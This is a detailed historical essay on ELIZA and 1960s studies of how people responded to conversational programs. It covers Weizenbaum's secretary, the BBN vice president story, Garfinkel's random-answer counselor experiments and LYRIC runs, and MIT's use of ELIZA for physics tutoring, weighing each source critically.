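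The book offers a reason why people might misjudge computers in particular. Weizenbaum wrote that most people do not understand computers at all, so unless they are very skeptical, they can explain a computer's intellectual feats only by analogy with "their own capacity to think". This extends Minsky's point by adding that an observer who cannot see the rules assumes the machine works as he does.

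Weizenbaum's main argument in the book was about which tasks people should give to computers. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may be correct, but he objected that computers would always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This objection differs from a concern about over-trust, which depends on how often a machine is wrong. Even if a computer sentenced every offender exactly as a good judge would, Weizenbaum would still think that people ought not to give it the job.

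In 1972 he also warned that when nobody is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis for challenging it. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on the book, gives law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as examples of decisions he would keep from computers, especially because large AI programs are incomprehensible. But Weizenbaum also held that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of robust theories. Better engineering could therefore answer his argument about responsibility, at least in part, but not his objection to computer judges.

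The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who had worked with Weizenbaum and then developed his own Doctor program at Stanford, disagreed with him about using machines for psychotherapy. In *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, McCorduck (2020) recalls Colby's argument that patients in state hospitals saw a therapist perhaps once a month, so a machine was better than no help at all. She sided with Colby. Weizenbaum replied that humans, not machines, should listen to other people's troubles, but this offered no alternative for patients who had nobody to listen to them.

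### Whether explanation breaks the illusion

Explaining a program does not always destroy its magic, since some people who knew they were talking to a program still treated it as a confidant. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time, still wanted privacy with it. McCorduck saw the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov confide his worries about his wife and children to Colby's program, although he knew that it was a machine.

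These cases weaken the maxim less than they seem to, because a person can know that something is a program without knowing its rules. Turing's second man had found out the rules, but neither Weizenbaum nor McCorduck mentions anyone showing the script to the secretary or Yershov, though Yershov, a computer scientist, could presumably have guessed the general idea. The maxim is also about whether people call a program intelligent, and people can confide in something they don't think is intelligent, such as a diary. Garfinkel's rival explanation, that users do the work of conversation for both sides, doesn't require users to hold any false belief that explaining the program could correct.

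A direct test would be to let half the subjects read the DOCTOR script and work out a few replies by hand, then compare how much each half confides. Weizenbaum proposed telling subjects that they were talking to a machine, but he did not propose showing them how it worked.

ELIZA's script accounts for every line the program produces, but for many later programs such an explanation would be incomplete. The St Andrews slide gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Someone may know how Deep Blue works in general and still not know why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov.

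### Why he built ELIZA

Shrager holds that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines. Much of the support for this view comes from the outline found at MIT, which Weizenbaum signed. In it he presented the mistaken feeling of being understood as a fact about communication between any two parties, citing clinical observation. According to ELIZAGEN, he then planned experiments on misunderstandings and how people repair them, discussed uses in education, and ended with the instruction "Build a mathematical model."

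Weizenbaum's comments to McCorduck for her history suggest a different motive. In her account, which Shrager quotes, he wanted to know whether simple rules could produce seemingly complex responses. She does not mention experiments on users, although she does say that an earlier question-answering program had led him to ask serious questions about mystification. He gave a similar account to the historian Daniel Crevier, whom Berry quotes. He said that he could not quickly solve the real problems of getting computers to converse in English, so he put all his "tricks" in "a bundle" and started on ELIZA.

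Both interviews took place long after the event, and the story may have become neater in memory. But Weizenbaum also wrote in the 1967 paper that much of his motivation came from attempts to make a computer understand what people typed to it. The outline and the proposed experiments are good evidence that he saw ELIZA as a research tool by the time he published it, but weaker evidence that he started it for that reason. He may well have had both aims. His surprise at users' reactions is a little hard to reconcile with Shrager's view, since someone who built a program to study how people misread machines should have expected some of them to misread it.

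## The stories about users, from the secretary to the psychiatrists

Weizenbaum's surprise, and most later claims about ELIZA's users, come from a handful of stories. As evidence, they are roughly like a doctor's case report of one patient's odd reaction to a drug, which says who saw the reaction, when, and what else might explain it. But the people who told the ELIZA stories left out a good deal of the detail expected in a case report, and one waited almost fifty years before writing his down.

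### The secretary

Weizenbaum first published the story of his secretary in his 1967 paper. She had watched him work on the program for a long time, and one day she asked to talk with it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote. He watched her type a few sentences, and then she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

He told the story again in 1976 in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in a passage that *Weizenbaum's secretary* (McCarty, 2023) quotes word for word. He also told it in an interview, part of which the podcast 99% Invisible later broadcast. Her request is the same in all three versions, but they differ on how she came to be at the keyboard. In the 1967 version, she asks for a turn. In the 1976 version, she simply "started conversing with it". In the recording, Weizenbaum asks her to his office, sits her down at the keyboard and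 looks over her shoulder to check that everything is working.

This difference affects what the request means. She may already have had something she wanted to type if she asked for a turn. But if her boss sat her down to try his program and read each word as she typed it, she had an obvious reason to want him gone. The 1967 version is the earliest and so probably the most reliable, but even in that version he was watching her type.

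Weizenbaum also drew different lessons from the story. In 1967 he took it as evidence of "the success with which the program maintains the illusion of understanding". In 1976 he used it to show how emotionally involved people became with the computer, which had startled him, and how "unequivocally" they anthropomorphized it. By then "of course, she knew" had become "surely knew", and he was inferring her knowledge from the months she had spent watching him. In the same passage he compared such reactions with the strong emotional ties that many programmers form with their computers, often after short exposures. Programmers know better than almost anyone that a computer is a machine, so his comparison suggests that people can become attached without believing anything false.

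The secretary's request for privacy was mainly about Weizenbaum's presence in the room. It suggests that she was about to type something she did not want him to read, which is some evidence that she meant to confide in the program. She may have felt that it understood her, or she may equally have wanted to see how it would respond to a rude remark about her boss. Nobody reported what she typed next, how long she stayed or whether she ever used the program again. If she did confide in it, she also needed some confidence that nobody would read the conversation afterwards, but that is trust in the people who ran the computer, not in the program.

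The story offers no support for the idea that she took ELIZA for a person or relied on what it told her.

Later writers have made the story stronger. In an IEEE Spectrum article, the secretary "insisted" that Weizenbaum leave. The article also says that users' sense of intimacy persisted even after he explained how the program worked. This would be strong evidence against his maxim that explaining a program breaks its spell, but the article cites no source, and neither of his two papers reports it. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* treats the secretary as the woman in the published conversation about the boyfriend, though Weizenbaum never said they were the same person. It gives her the opening lines of that conversation and has her ask him to leave just after she types that she is unhappy.

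### The search for her name

Weizenbaum did not name the secretary in any of these accounts. In March 2023 McCarty, a scholar of digital humanities, asked members of an email list to look for her name if they were ever in the MIT archive. Rebecca Roach wrote about her own search for the "mysterious missing secretary" in the online magazine The Conversation.

Berry and Ciston took up the question in March 2024. They searched the lists of Project MAC's administrative and support staff for people who had stayed for the whole period in which Weizenbaum wrote the program, and found two or three. An informant who had worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s also remembered his secretary demonstrating ELIZA, and said she was the "young lady" of the published conversation. That August, Berry and Ciston added that they now believed they knew the secretary's name "with a high degree of certainty". They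 did not give it, but said they were debating how to acknowledge her.

Berry and Ciston had earlier wondered whether both women were inventions or composites, since Weizenbaum enjoyed setting up a trick and then revealing it. A name would make it much less likely that he invented the secretary, but he is still the only witness to what she did at the keyboard.

### The "young lady"

Readers can see what the user typed in the conversation about the boyfriend, which seems to make it better evidence than the secretary's story, but her words differ between versions. Berry and Ciston set several versions side by side. In all three versions below, ELIZA says it is sorry to hear she is depressed, and then asks whether coming here will help her not to be unhappy.

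| Version | Her reply to the sympathy | Her reply to the question |
|---|---|---|
| MIT archive, March 1965 | "He's right. I am unhappy." | "Perhaps I could learn to get along with father." |
| Project MAC report | "he's right. i am unhappy" | "i need some help, that much is clear" |
| 1966 paper | "It's true. I am unhappy." | "I need some help, that much seems certain." |

The rewording between the Project MAC report and the 1966 paper affects only text that ELIZA discarded at a period or a comma. Someone could therefore polish the woman's side of the conversation without changing the program's replies, and the published version would still match what the restored program prints.

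The March 1965 version differs more, because its user never mentions a mother. Hay traced later changes to the program and script that could explain some differences in ELIZA's replies, but not in what the user typed.

Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations. The ELIZAGEN page *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* goes further and calls the dialogue "almost certainly constructed", or at least greatly cleaned up from a real one. Descriptions of the user also vary. She is a "distraught young lady" in a 1965 magazine article by Andrew Weil and a "young lady" in the Project MAC report, but only a "user" in Weizenbaum's two papers. In the 1976 book she is both a "young lady" and a "patient", and the secretary appears only a few pages later, which may be why later retellings merged the two women.

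The conversation is a fair sample of what DOCTOR could print, and Weizenbaum presented it as typical in 1966. It is poor evidence that anyone confided in the program, because nobody knows whether a real person typed those sentences in that order or meant them.

### The vice president at the teletype

The best-documented case of someone mistaking the program for a human comes from Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the consulting company where Cosell wrote his Lisp copy. Daniel Bobrow told the story in an undated typescript, *A Turing Test Passed*. Lane and colleagues describe him as the recent MIT graduate in charge of the company's AI work. The Computer History Museum also lists *How ELIZA Passed the Turing Test* (Bobrow, 1967), which is presumably the same story and later appeared in a book on the computer revolution.

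At about nine one Saturday morning, a BBN vice president who sold the company's Telcomp computer service came to the computer room, hoping to use the machine for a demonstration. Someone who had just got a Lisp version of DOCTOR running had left a note on the teletype, an electric typewriter connected to the computer, telling people to type all messages there and end each with a period. Bobrow often used the computer from a teletype at home, so the vice president took the note to mean that the two teletypes were linked and that he was typing to Bobrow.

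When he asked about using the computer that morning, the program asked why he wanted to know. He explained that he might make some additional sales, and it asked why he wasn't sure. He typed that this was ridiculous, and it asked what he meant by that. When he demanded to know whether there was any reason he couldn't use the computer, it told him to say more about his "perspective customers", repeating his mistake for "prospective". He then typed a phone number and told Bobrow to call him, but he forgot the period that marked the end of a message, so the program kept waiting and printed nothing.

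The vice president thought Bobrow was playing games with him. He phoned, woke Bobrow from a deep sleep, and asked why he was being so snotty. Bobrow replied, "What do you mean why am I being snotty to you?", much as DOCTOR would have. The vice president read him the whole exchange, and Bobrow only laughed. Bobrow writes that it took a while to convince the vice president that he had been typing to the computer.

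Bobrow took part in that phone call, and the teletype had printed the typed conversation, so he had more evidence than most people who tell such stories. But he was not in the room during the typing, and he clearly enjoyed telling the story. The program was also a copy of DOCTOR, although the title names ELIZA.

Both of Bobrow's titles mention a Turing test, in which a judge knows that one of the parties may be a machine and asks questions to find out which. The vice president had instead decided, before the program printed anything, that he was typing to Bobrow, and six replies did not change his mind. He explained each odd reply as rudeness, which fits Weizenbaum's account of how people protect their first assumption. He did not trust the program in the ordinary sense of the word, and by the end he did not trust Bobrow either. He told the program nothing private, and its replies only made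 him angrier.

A similar story about a psychiatrist is much harder to believe. Worley (2023), in *AI crosses the AGI threshold*, copied it from a textbook by James Martin, who credited it to Weil's 1965 article. In the story, the psychiatrist does not know that he is typing to a program. He complains to his unseen colleague that a computer program at MIT will ruin their profession, and says no computer could converse as his colleague does. He then asks whether a computer could raise a new topic. The program replies that he seems to have avoided speaking of his parents altogether.

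The dialogue works so well as comedy that somebody probably wrote or heavily edited it. The published DOCTOR script contains no line about avoiding the subject of parents, though earlier scripts may have differed. Worley also remembers reading a different version, though he doesn't say where, in which the psychiatrist had just toured a computer-based clinic and sat down at the one machine that was connected to ELIZA. If the incident happened, the psychiatrist took the program for a person and confided in it, but the retellings give little reason to think it did.

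### The psychiatrists who wanted to use it

Weizenbaum also told stories about psychiatrists who knew that ELIZA was a program. In a 1972 interview with McCorduck, quoted by Berry and Ciston, he called most of them "instant converts". He said many psychiatrists around Cambridge kept telling him it was "great stuff" and urging him to develop it for psychiatric use. He gave no number, and by 1972 he had reason to remember their enthusiasm as excessive, since he was moving toward the argument he later made in a book, that such work should be left to people.

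Some psychiatrists did seriously propose computer therapy in print. In February 1966, a month after the ELIZA paper, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966), in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, proposed treating patients with a conversational program of their own. They expected that a time-sharing computer designed for the purpose could handle several hundred patients an hour, and thought it could help hospitals that were short of therapists. Human therapists would help design and run the system, which would make them more efficient rather than replace them. They wrote that the program needed more work before clinical use and that its value depended on whether the method proved beneficial.

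This proposal concerns trust in the sense of letting a machine decide what happens next. Colby and his co-authors proposed it for patients rather than for themselves. Given the conditions they attached, it is weak evidence of over-trust, especially as there were hardly any results yet to judge the program by. Colby later argued that herding thousands of patients into mental hospitals was dehumanizing, and that computers might help to treat them more humanely.

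In a later news interview that 99% Invisible includes, Colby said that if a patient reported feeling depressed, "I would sympathize with you, and so will the machine." If he meant only that the program would print a sympathetic sentence, he was right, as DOCTOR did so whenever the rule for "depressed" fit. If he meant that it would feel sympathy, then an expert who had built such programs was crediting them with far more than they had. We can't tell from one sentence which he meant. He also dismissed the claim that therapy needs "a live, warm human body" as an opinion rather than a fact, and somebody could indeed have tested it.

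Weizenbaum's first public answer to Colby was mild. In 1967 he wrote that psychotherapy was not his field, that the material might conceivably lead to some therapeutic developments, and that unsolved technical problems would delay Colby's plan for a very long time. He later objected on moral grounds. McCorduck recalls on 99% Invisible that Weizenbaum attacked Colby at professional meetings, calling the work "a wicked thing to do" and saying Colby should be punished for it.

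Weizenbaum remembered the psychiatrists at Massachusetts General Hospital as more careful. Gardner Quarton, a professor of psychiatry at Harvard Medical School, took an interest in ELIZA while Weizenbaum was developing it, and the two began to work together. Weizenbaum told McCorduck that the hospital group was very cautious about using the program with patients and helped him "guard against the other guys". In her memoir, however, McCorduck says that Colby was not alone in his hopes and that similar work was under way at the same hospital. Quarton and his colleagues described their research in print as a study of how two people converse. If that was how the hospital was using ELIZA, the two accounts are compatible, because an outsider could easily have mistaken the research for work on computer therapy.

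### The professors who laughed

In a recollection dated December 2014 and published by ELIZAGEN, Jeff Barnett described very different experts. He was a programmer at the System Development Corporation (SDC), which also had a version of ELIZA in the 1960s. He wrote that after Playboy ran an article about the program, SDC received "all sorts of calls" from therapists who wanted to contribute their expertise. So many called that the staff prepared a stock letter and a phone script to put them off. This supports Weizenbaum's claim that many therapists were interested, and Barnett had no part in Weizenbaum's quarrel with Colby. But the therapists who offered to help presumably thought the program needed improving.

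Then Barnett's colleague John Burger invited a married couple, both psychology professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to see DOCTOR. Barnett had the job of preventing any damage. Both visitors laughed and kept saying that the program was perfect, and one of them eventually explained that it was perfect for showing students "exactly how NOT to do Rogerian therapy".

Barnett wrote this down almost fifty years later and wasn't sure he had the name of the therapy right. The professors were judging a demonstration, and he doesn't say whether either of them typed anything about themselves. But they were experts in the field, and they found the same kind of program that impressed the psychiatrists in Cambridge ridiculous. They knew what a Rogerian therapist is supposed to do with a patient's words, so they could see what was missing.

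In the same recollection, Barnett describes a group of users who almost never appear in histories of ELIZA. SDC's speech researchers worked through the night, and when their spouses and partners visited and got in the way, the researchers sat them down with ELIZA to keep them amused. When the computer that ran it became unavailable at night, Barnett spent a weekend writing a Lisp system for another machine, just to keep the visitors happy. He mentions no one who asked for privacy or thought the program was human. They may still have confided in it, but as far as he recalled, they used it for entertainment.

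### What a handful of cases can establish

One reliable case is enough to show that a reaction can happen. If Bobrow's account is accurate, a competent adult can exchange half a dozen messages with a simple program and believe throughout that he is arguing with a colleague. Yershov's talk with Colby's program shows that someone can also confide in something he knows is a machine.

The stories can't show how common these reactions were, because nobody counted the people who used the programs and reacted in some other way. The stories are also a biased sample, because people repeat what surprised them. Weizenbaum had more reason to remember a secretary who sent him out of the room than one who typed three lines and went back to work. The story of the laughing professors survives only because Barnett wrote about them in 2014.

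The stories don't show which kinds of people were most susceptible either. Most of the people in them happened to be near a computer in the 1960s, such as the staff of computing projects and their guests. The contrast between the converts in Cambridge and the two professors in Los Angeles suggests that professional training alone did not determine who was susceptible, but the number of converts is unknown and there were only two professors.

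The causes are just as uncertain, since several things could have produced the reaction in each case. The vice president had a misleading note and a colleague who really did work from home. The secretary's boss was standing behind her. Turkle, who later talked to many users, met some who carefully avoided questions that would make ELIZA print nonsense, because they wanted to keep the illusion going. Such users would look convinced to an observer.

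## Experiments with ELIZA and similar programs, 1967 to 1969

Anecdotes leave out the users who typed a few lines and felt nothing in particular. An experiment can include them if the researchers give everyone the same instructions and count every reaction. In 1967 Gardner Quarton, Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch of Massachusetts General Hospital published a study in which subjects conversed with ELIZA. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had spent two decades running experiments on how people make sense of one another, joined their discussions soon afterwards.

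### The hospital study

Three researchers at a psychiatric laboratory across the river from MIT published *Man-machine natural language exchanges based on selected features of unrestricted input* (1967) in two parts in the Journal of Psychiatric Research. Part I describes how they developed the time-shared computer as a tool for studying conversation between two people, and Part II describes how they used it.

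When two people talk, each adapts to the other. If a patient's answers get shorter, a researcher can't easily tell whether the patient or the therapist has changed. ELIZA answered by fixed rules, so it held one side of the conversation steady. In a passage Shrager quotes, the team wrote that the program "allows the stabilization of one party", which makes it possible to test hypotheses systematically. For example, a researcher could change a single rule in the script and see whether people then wrote longer answers.

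The team was studying communication rather than trust. They noticed that ELIZA's plausible replies often led to "dispute over the alleged intelligence of the computer", but worried that such disputes would distract people from what they could learn about conversation from the program.

In their later accounts, Shrager, Eisenmann and colleagues, and Berry and Ciston (2024) don't report how many subjects the study had, what the team told them, what it measured, or how many thought a person was replying. Without these details, readers can't judge from the study how readily people took ELIZA for a human. The instructions matter as much as the count, because if the team told subjects that a psychiatrist was typing, a high count would mainly show that people believe what hospital staff tell them. Weizenbaum told new users of DOCTOR to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, and none of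 the later writers mentions whether the hospital did the same.

Berry and Ciston reprint a few lines from Part II. A subject types that he or she has been very depressed, and the program asks to hear more about "these feelings". The subject replies that the feelings usually start on going to work. The program asks for a little more detail, and the subject begins, "Well, it just happens that", before the excerpt ends. Neither of the program's replies repeats any specific detail the subject typed, and the second would suit almost any sentence. The subject still continues, perhaps feeling understood, or perhaps only because a researcher had asked for a conversation.

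Longer records survive among Garfinkel's papers. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* reports that they include a series of printouts of conversations between the original program and subjects in the hospital study. According to the page, these are the only known real conversations with the program, since the published one about the boyfriend is probably not a genuine record.

The script the hospital used, YapYap, was among the same papers. It was a slightly modified version of the original ELIZA script, and Shrager reports that it exactly recreates the recorded conversations, which is good evidence that the program's lines are genuine. With the script, researchers can also trace each reply to the rule that produced it, and so separate what the program contributed from what the subject read into it.

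The printouts show that people other than Weizenbaum's staff had conversations with ELIZA. Because the transcripts record only what these people typed, someone would have had to ask them who they thought they were typing to.

### Random answers taken as advice

Garfinkel began his own experiments long before ELIZA existed. In 1946, while teaching for a few months at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, he had people ask questions and answered "yes" or "no" at random, without telling them so. Eisenmann and colleagues describe this as the first of many such experiments.

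Garfinkel described the best-known version of the experiment, from the late 1950s, in his book *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). He told ten undergraduates that the research was exploring alternatives to psychotherapy. Each student explained a serious personal problem, then used a microphone to ask a supposed counselor in another room yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the student disconnected the microphone and recorded his thoughts about the answer. The "counselor" read the answers from a list that Garfinkel had prepared with a table of random numbers.

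The students had little trouble making sense of the answers. Some said they knew at a glance what the counselor meant. If an answer puzzled them, they asked another question to find out what he "had in mind", or waited for later answers to make it clearer. One Jewish student wanted to know whether to keep dating a girl who wasn't Jewish. He asked whether he should continue even if his father approved only to be a good father, and the randomly chosen answer was yes. This surprised him, but he took it as the counselor's considered opinion and decided that the counselor probably didn't know how sensitive his father was.

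Several students did suspect a trick. They were reluctant to act on the suspicion, though, and it faded when the next answers seemed sensible.

These answers had even less to do with what the students said than ELIZA's replies had with what its users typed, and no computer was involved. ELIZA therefore probably did not owe its success mainly to a special awe of machines. The students were not foolish, because Garfinkel had deceived them about the counselor, and people who describe a serious problem to a counselor have good reason to assume that the counselor is listening.

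The experiment was small. Eisenmann and colleagues write that participants were often more satisfied with random answers, and they attribute this to the extra work of making sense of them. The finding is hard to assess because Garfinkel had no comparison group with a counselor who listened and answered honestly. Eisenmann and colleagues also do not say how he measured satisfaction.

The students also asked for advice about real decisions, so this experiment comes closer to showing reliance than any of the stories about DOCTOR. A random answer to a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, so a student who ended a relationship because of one would have trusted the counselor far too much. But Garfinkel recorded how the students interpreted the advice, not whether they followed it.

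Garfinkel's earlier doctoral research at Harvard came closer to measuring deference. He played people a recorded interview in which a medical school candidate behaved rudely, then told them that an expert had rated the candidate among the best. Some changed their assessment to match the expert's. Others looked for mistakes in their own judgment and also questioned the expert's. A tutoring program that marks a correct answer wrong would put a student in much the same position, although Garfinkel's subjects were dealing with a human authority.

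### The other violinist

Garfinkel knew about ELIZA by 1966, when he described programs like it in a grant proposal to the US Air Force. They were attractive because a researcher could read the rules behind everything the machine printed, while the user could not. If the rule behind a reply is known and trivial, any deeper meaning the user finds in it must come from the user.

Garfinkel listed several conditions that an experimenter could vary, including the instructions and whether users believed their partner was a human or a machine. Weizenbaum had proposed varying both in his 1966 paper. Garfinkel added the way the text appeared, which could be one line at a time on a screen or a growing printed record of the conversation. This could matter a good deal with ELIZA, because users who can look back at earlier replies are more likely to notice when one is repeated.

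While at Harvard in the academic year 1967–68, Garfinkel recorded a series of discussions with the hospital team. In March 1968 he told them that ELIZA supplied only half of an exchange, so nobody could understand what it was doing "until you get the other violinist". He agreed with Weizenbaum that the program's rules were not mysterious, but he thought Weizenbaum had explained the rules and left out the part that needed explaining, which was what the user did with the replies.

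In the "Bullies." exchange, a counter and a queue fully explain why ELIZA brought up the boyfriend when it did. The line seems perceptive only because a reader connects the boyfriend's pressure with the father's fear.

### Fifteen runs of LYRIC

Back at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Garfinkel continued with LYRIC, short for "Language for Your Remote Instruction by Computer". Leonard and Gloria Silvern had developed it in 1966 to teach college students physics and mathematics. Garfinkel and his student William Korn used it for conversation instead. They started from a script called TALK, which another UCLA programmer had based on YapYap, the hospital's psychiatric script, and a copy of it named COUCH.

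Garfinkel often studied social rules by breaking them. Someone who stands facing the other passengers in a crowded elevator quickly discovers a rule about which way to face, though nobody taught it to them. He tried the same thing with LYRIC in February 1969, looking for ways to make the conversation go wrong.

In one run, LYRIC began by printing a message that the miracles of modern science had enabled the two parties to talk despite being "physically (and conceptually)" in different situations, which left it somewhat unclear what the user was talking to. Garfinkel then typed almost nothing except hesitations, followed by long rows of dots. LYRIC responded to "Uh" with PLEASE ELABORATE, and to "Well" with I UNDERSTAND PERFECTLY. TELL ME MORE. When he typed that he was still thinking and needed another minute, it asked him, for the second time in a row, what he thought about it. Its response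 to "Um" was HAVE YOU ALWAYS FELT THAT WAY? Finally, he typed that he knew what he wanted to say, and paused again. LYRIC printed MY OPINION ISN'T IMPORTANT, followed by MACHINE DOWN.

LYRIC treated "um" as a finished remark and responded to it, whereas a human listener would hear a request for time and wait. Most users would never have exposed this weakness, because they typed complete sentences and then stopped. Garfinkel did not spell out what he was looking for, but the run shows that users had been dividing their thoughts into complete turns without noticing it, which the program could not do for them.

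Korn tried to disrupt LYRIC in a different way, by answering its questions with the words of the Beatles song "Happiness Is a Warm Gun". The program eventually printed an apology and a message that it had to return control to its supervisor.

The two men also wrote scripts of their own. GABBER answered sentences containing "my", such as one about problems with "my mother", with YOUR WHAT? Korn thought this was funny. Two other scripts, PERM01 and PERM02, randomized the program's responses, so nobody could predict them from GABBER's. They were in effect a computerized form of the yes-or-no experiment. If one group of users had talked to GABBER and another to PERM01, their reactions would have shown how much ELIZA's keyword matching contributed. If both groups had found the replies equally sensible, Weizenbaum's carefully ranked rules would have mattered very little.

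In the runs that Eisenmann and colleagues describe, however, Garfinkel and Korn were at the keyboard themselves. They knew the scripts and were trying to cause trouble, so their behavior is weak evidence about ordinary users. Several runs also ended with MACHINE DOWN, and measuring how long people will tolerate bad replies requires a program that keeps running until they lose patience. Garfinkel's archive holds fifteen LYRIC runs. He never published the work, which probably stopped because he failed to get a grant for it.

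In a note he wrote after one of the runs, he distinguished between a finished transcript, which he called a "docile text", and the same conversation as someone goes through it for the first time. A reader of the printout can see at a glance that a program gave the same kind of empty reply six times, but the user had only the lines so far, and each new reply might have made sense of the earlier ones. Transcripts therefore tend to make users look more gullible than they were.

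### Normal obligations or delusion

Garfinkel's explanation rests on his "Trust Conditions", the shared rules and presumed competence that people take for granted whenever they interact. Each person also assumes that the other does the same.

These conditions leave room for vagueness. If a colleague says "I've put the thing on your desk", most people go and look at the desk without asking her to define "thing". Garfinkel called this "let it pass". He also thought every agreement carries an unspoken "et cetera", an understanding that people may stretch the rules to cover cases nobody foresaw.

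ELIZA's users made the same allowances for the program as they would for a colleague. Garfinkel thought the extra effort made the conversation feel more worthwhile.

This is close to Weizenbaum's own account from 1967. He pointed out that conversation between two people also breaks down when one of them is wrong about what the other takes for granted, and that many comedies depend on this. But Garfinkel's view conflicts with what Weizenbaum wrote in 1976, when he referred to "delusional thinking".

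They also differed over whether a researcher should correct the people he studies. At a meeting in Los Angeles in 1964, the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that witches are obviously not real and that sociologists should help correct the belief in them. Garfinkel replied, "You god damn better believe in witches", or you are not doing your job. He meant that a sociologist's job was to explain how people come to treat witches as real. Eisenmann and colleagues apply this to ELIZA and conclude that the meanings users produced with it were not illusions.

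That is reasonable if "meaning" refers to what a person gets out of a conversation. The student with the sensitive father may well have understood his own problem better after the session. But he also wrongly believed that a counselor had considered his question and formed an opinion. Garfinkel's approach explains how he made sense of the answer, but not whether he should have followed it. Anyone concerned about over-trust has to answer that question, just as a parent who buys a witch's remedy for a sick child needs to know whether it works.

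### When the program keeps failing

The two explanations lead to different expectations about how users will react to repeated bad replies from a program. If Garfinkel is right, users will at first try to repair the conversation by rephrasing, asking what the program meant or letting odd replies pass. After several failed repairs, they will stop treating it as competent. People who know it is a program should start in much the same way, because the obligations come with taking part in a conversation.

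If Weizenbaum meant "delusion" in the ordinary sense, the delusion should survive most failures, and telling users the truth should not help much, though he did not make this prediction himself. His earlier account, in which users explain away odd replies until their image of the partner collapses, leads to nearly the same expectation as Garfinkel's.

The evidence modestly favors Garfinkel's explanation over the claim that users were deluded. His students worked hard to make sense of random answers they thought came from a person, so people can do this without any strange belief about machines. The students' suspicions also rose and fell with the quality of the answers, which suggests they were paying attention. But Garfinkel did not make the answers steadily worse, so the experiment could not show when the students would have given up.

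Bobrow's vice president partly fits the same pattern. He stopped assuming that the other party was cooperating, but still assumed that it was Bobrow. The best evidence of a more stubborn assumption comes from Weizenbaum's subjects who were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he reported too little about them for this to be strong evidence.

None of this evidence can show whether Garfinkel's view or Weizenbaum's 1967 view is right, because both expected users' goodwill to run out after enough bad replies and neither said how many.

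An experimenter could still have tested whether false beliefs mattered. Half the subjects would know they were typing to a program, half would think it was a person, and the replies would become random after the tenth exchange. If both groups persisted for about as long, conversational habit would probably explain most of their persistence. If those who knew about the program gave up much sooner, the others' patience would have depended largely on their mistaken belief. Garfinkel had the random scripts needed for this test and had named the user's belief as something to vary, but there is no record that he ran the comparison.

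The 1969 result might not have lasted in any case. Typing to a computer was still so new that subjects did not know how many odd replies were normal, and a first session could easily have made them unusually patient. Eisenmann and colleagues compare ELIZA's failures with those of automated telephone hotlines. Callers who have used several such hotlines often ask for a human after the first wrong answer.

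## ELIZA as a physics tutor at MIT, 1966 to 1968

Edwin Taylor, a physicist at MIT's Education Research Center, used ELIZA to tutor students in special relativity. Unlike DOCTOR, the tutoring system had to tell users when their answers were wrong. Walter Daniels helped with the programming. Paul Hayward, a physics undergraduate, wrote his bachelor's thesis on the system in 1967, with Taylor as his adviser, and then wrote a manual for people writing lessons for it.

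The tutoring program evaluated students' answers and selected the next question, so students could rely on it to assess their work and direct their learning.

In *ELIZA Scriptwriter's Manual*, Hayward (1968) wrote that the basic problem was to make the computer understand "as well as possible" what the student was saying. Weizenbaum had chosen the psychiatric interview for DOCTOR so he could avoid this problem.

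### A script that could branch and calculate

The tutoring version looked for keywords and matched patterns much as the 1966 program did, but a matching rule now led to a labeled place in a second part of the script rather than straight to a reply. That part worked as a small computer program, in a language Weizenbaum had developed, and could print a sentence, do a calculation, check a condition or jump to another label before the student typed again.

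A script could also store information in variables. One of Hayward's examples is a student's score, which a lesson could use to move on to harder or easier material. He gave a formula that subtracts a quarter of a point for each wrong answer:

score = 100 × (R − W/4) / (R + W)

Here R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. A student with eight right and two wrong would score 75.

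The early ELIZA code crashed when a sentence contained a number, which would have made it useless for physics. The tutoring version could check whether a number was within a given range or close enough to a target. A lesson on falling objects could therefore accept both 9.8 and 9.81 without listing each one.

ELIZA could also keep track of which question the student was answering. In one of Hayward's sample scripts, the program asks whether the student has studied quantum mechanics. If he types "yes", it asks whether he enjoyed it, and a second "yes" produces THAT'S GOOD. If he types "no", it asks whether he will study it, and a second "no" produces THAT'S TOO BAD. With the opening question, the script stored a list of places to go after a yes, a no or anything else. ELIZA discarded the list after using it, so the second answer got the script's ordinary reply to "yes" or "no".

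The original program would have struggled to teach without these additions. In *ELIZA SPACKS script output (Taylor 1968)*, Shrager (2024) tried to teach George Orwell's novel *Animal Farm* with Hay's modern copy of the 1966 program and a script whose facts came from ChatGPT. When Shrager asked who represents the working class, the program replied that Moses represents religion, specifically the Russian Orthodox Church. It had found a keyword and printed a statement attached to it. The statement is a standard reading of the novel, but it doesn't answer the question.

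Taylor's group also used the extended version for subjects other than physics. According to Shrager, Taylor's 1968 article also prints a tutoring dialogue about a poem, and its sequence of questions would be hard to reproduce with the original ELIZA. By November 1967, Michael Knudsen had added a way for scripts to control a slide projector, so a student could answer a question by typing the coordinates of a point in a picture.

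### How the WOOD script marked an answer

The first example in Hayward's manual is a guessing game called WOOD. The program prints that it is thinking of a wooden object found in a house, and the user has to guess the object. The answer is a chair. The script has only two keywords, CHAIR and TABLE, and CHAIR has the higher rank.

The script handles the four answers in Hayward's sample conversation as follows. As in the original, a 0 in a pattern matches any number of words and a 1 matches exactly one.

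| Answer | Pattern that fits | Label | Printed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| the floor | none, because there is no keyword | NOKEY | NO. TRY AGAIN. |
| a table | (0 TABLE 0) | XX | YOU ARE WRONG. IT IS NOT A TABLE. |
| it is not a chair | (0 NOT 1 CHAIR 0) | XX | YOU ARE WRONG. IT IS A CHAIR. |
| it is a chair | (0 CHAIR 0) | YY | YOU ARE RIGHT. IT IS A CHAIR. |

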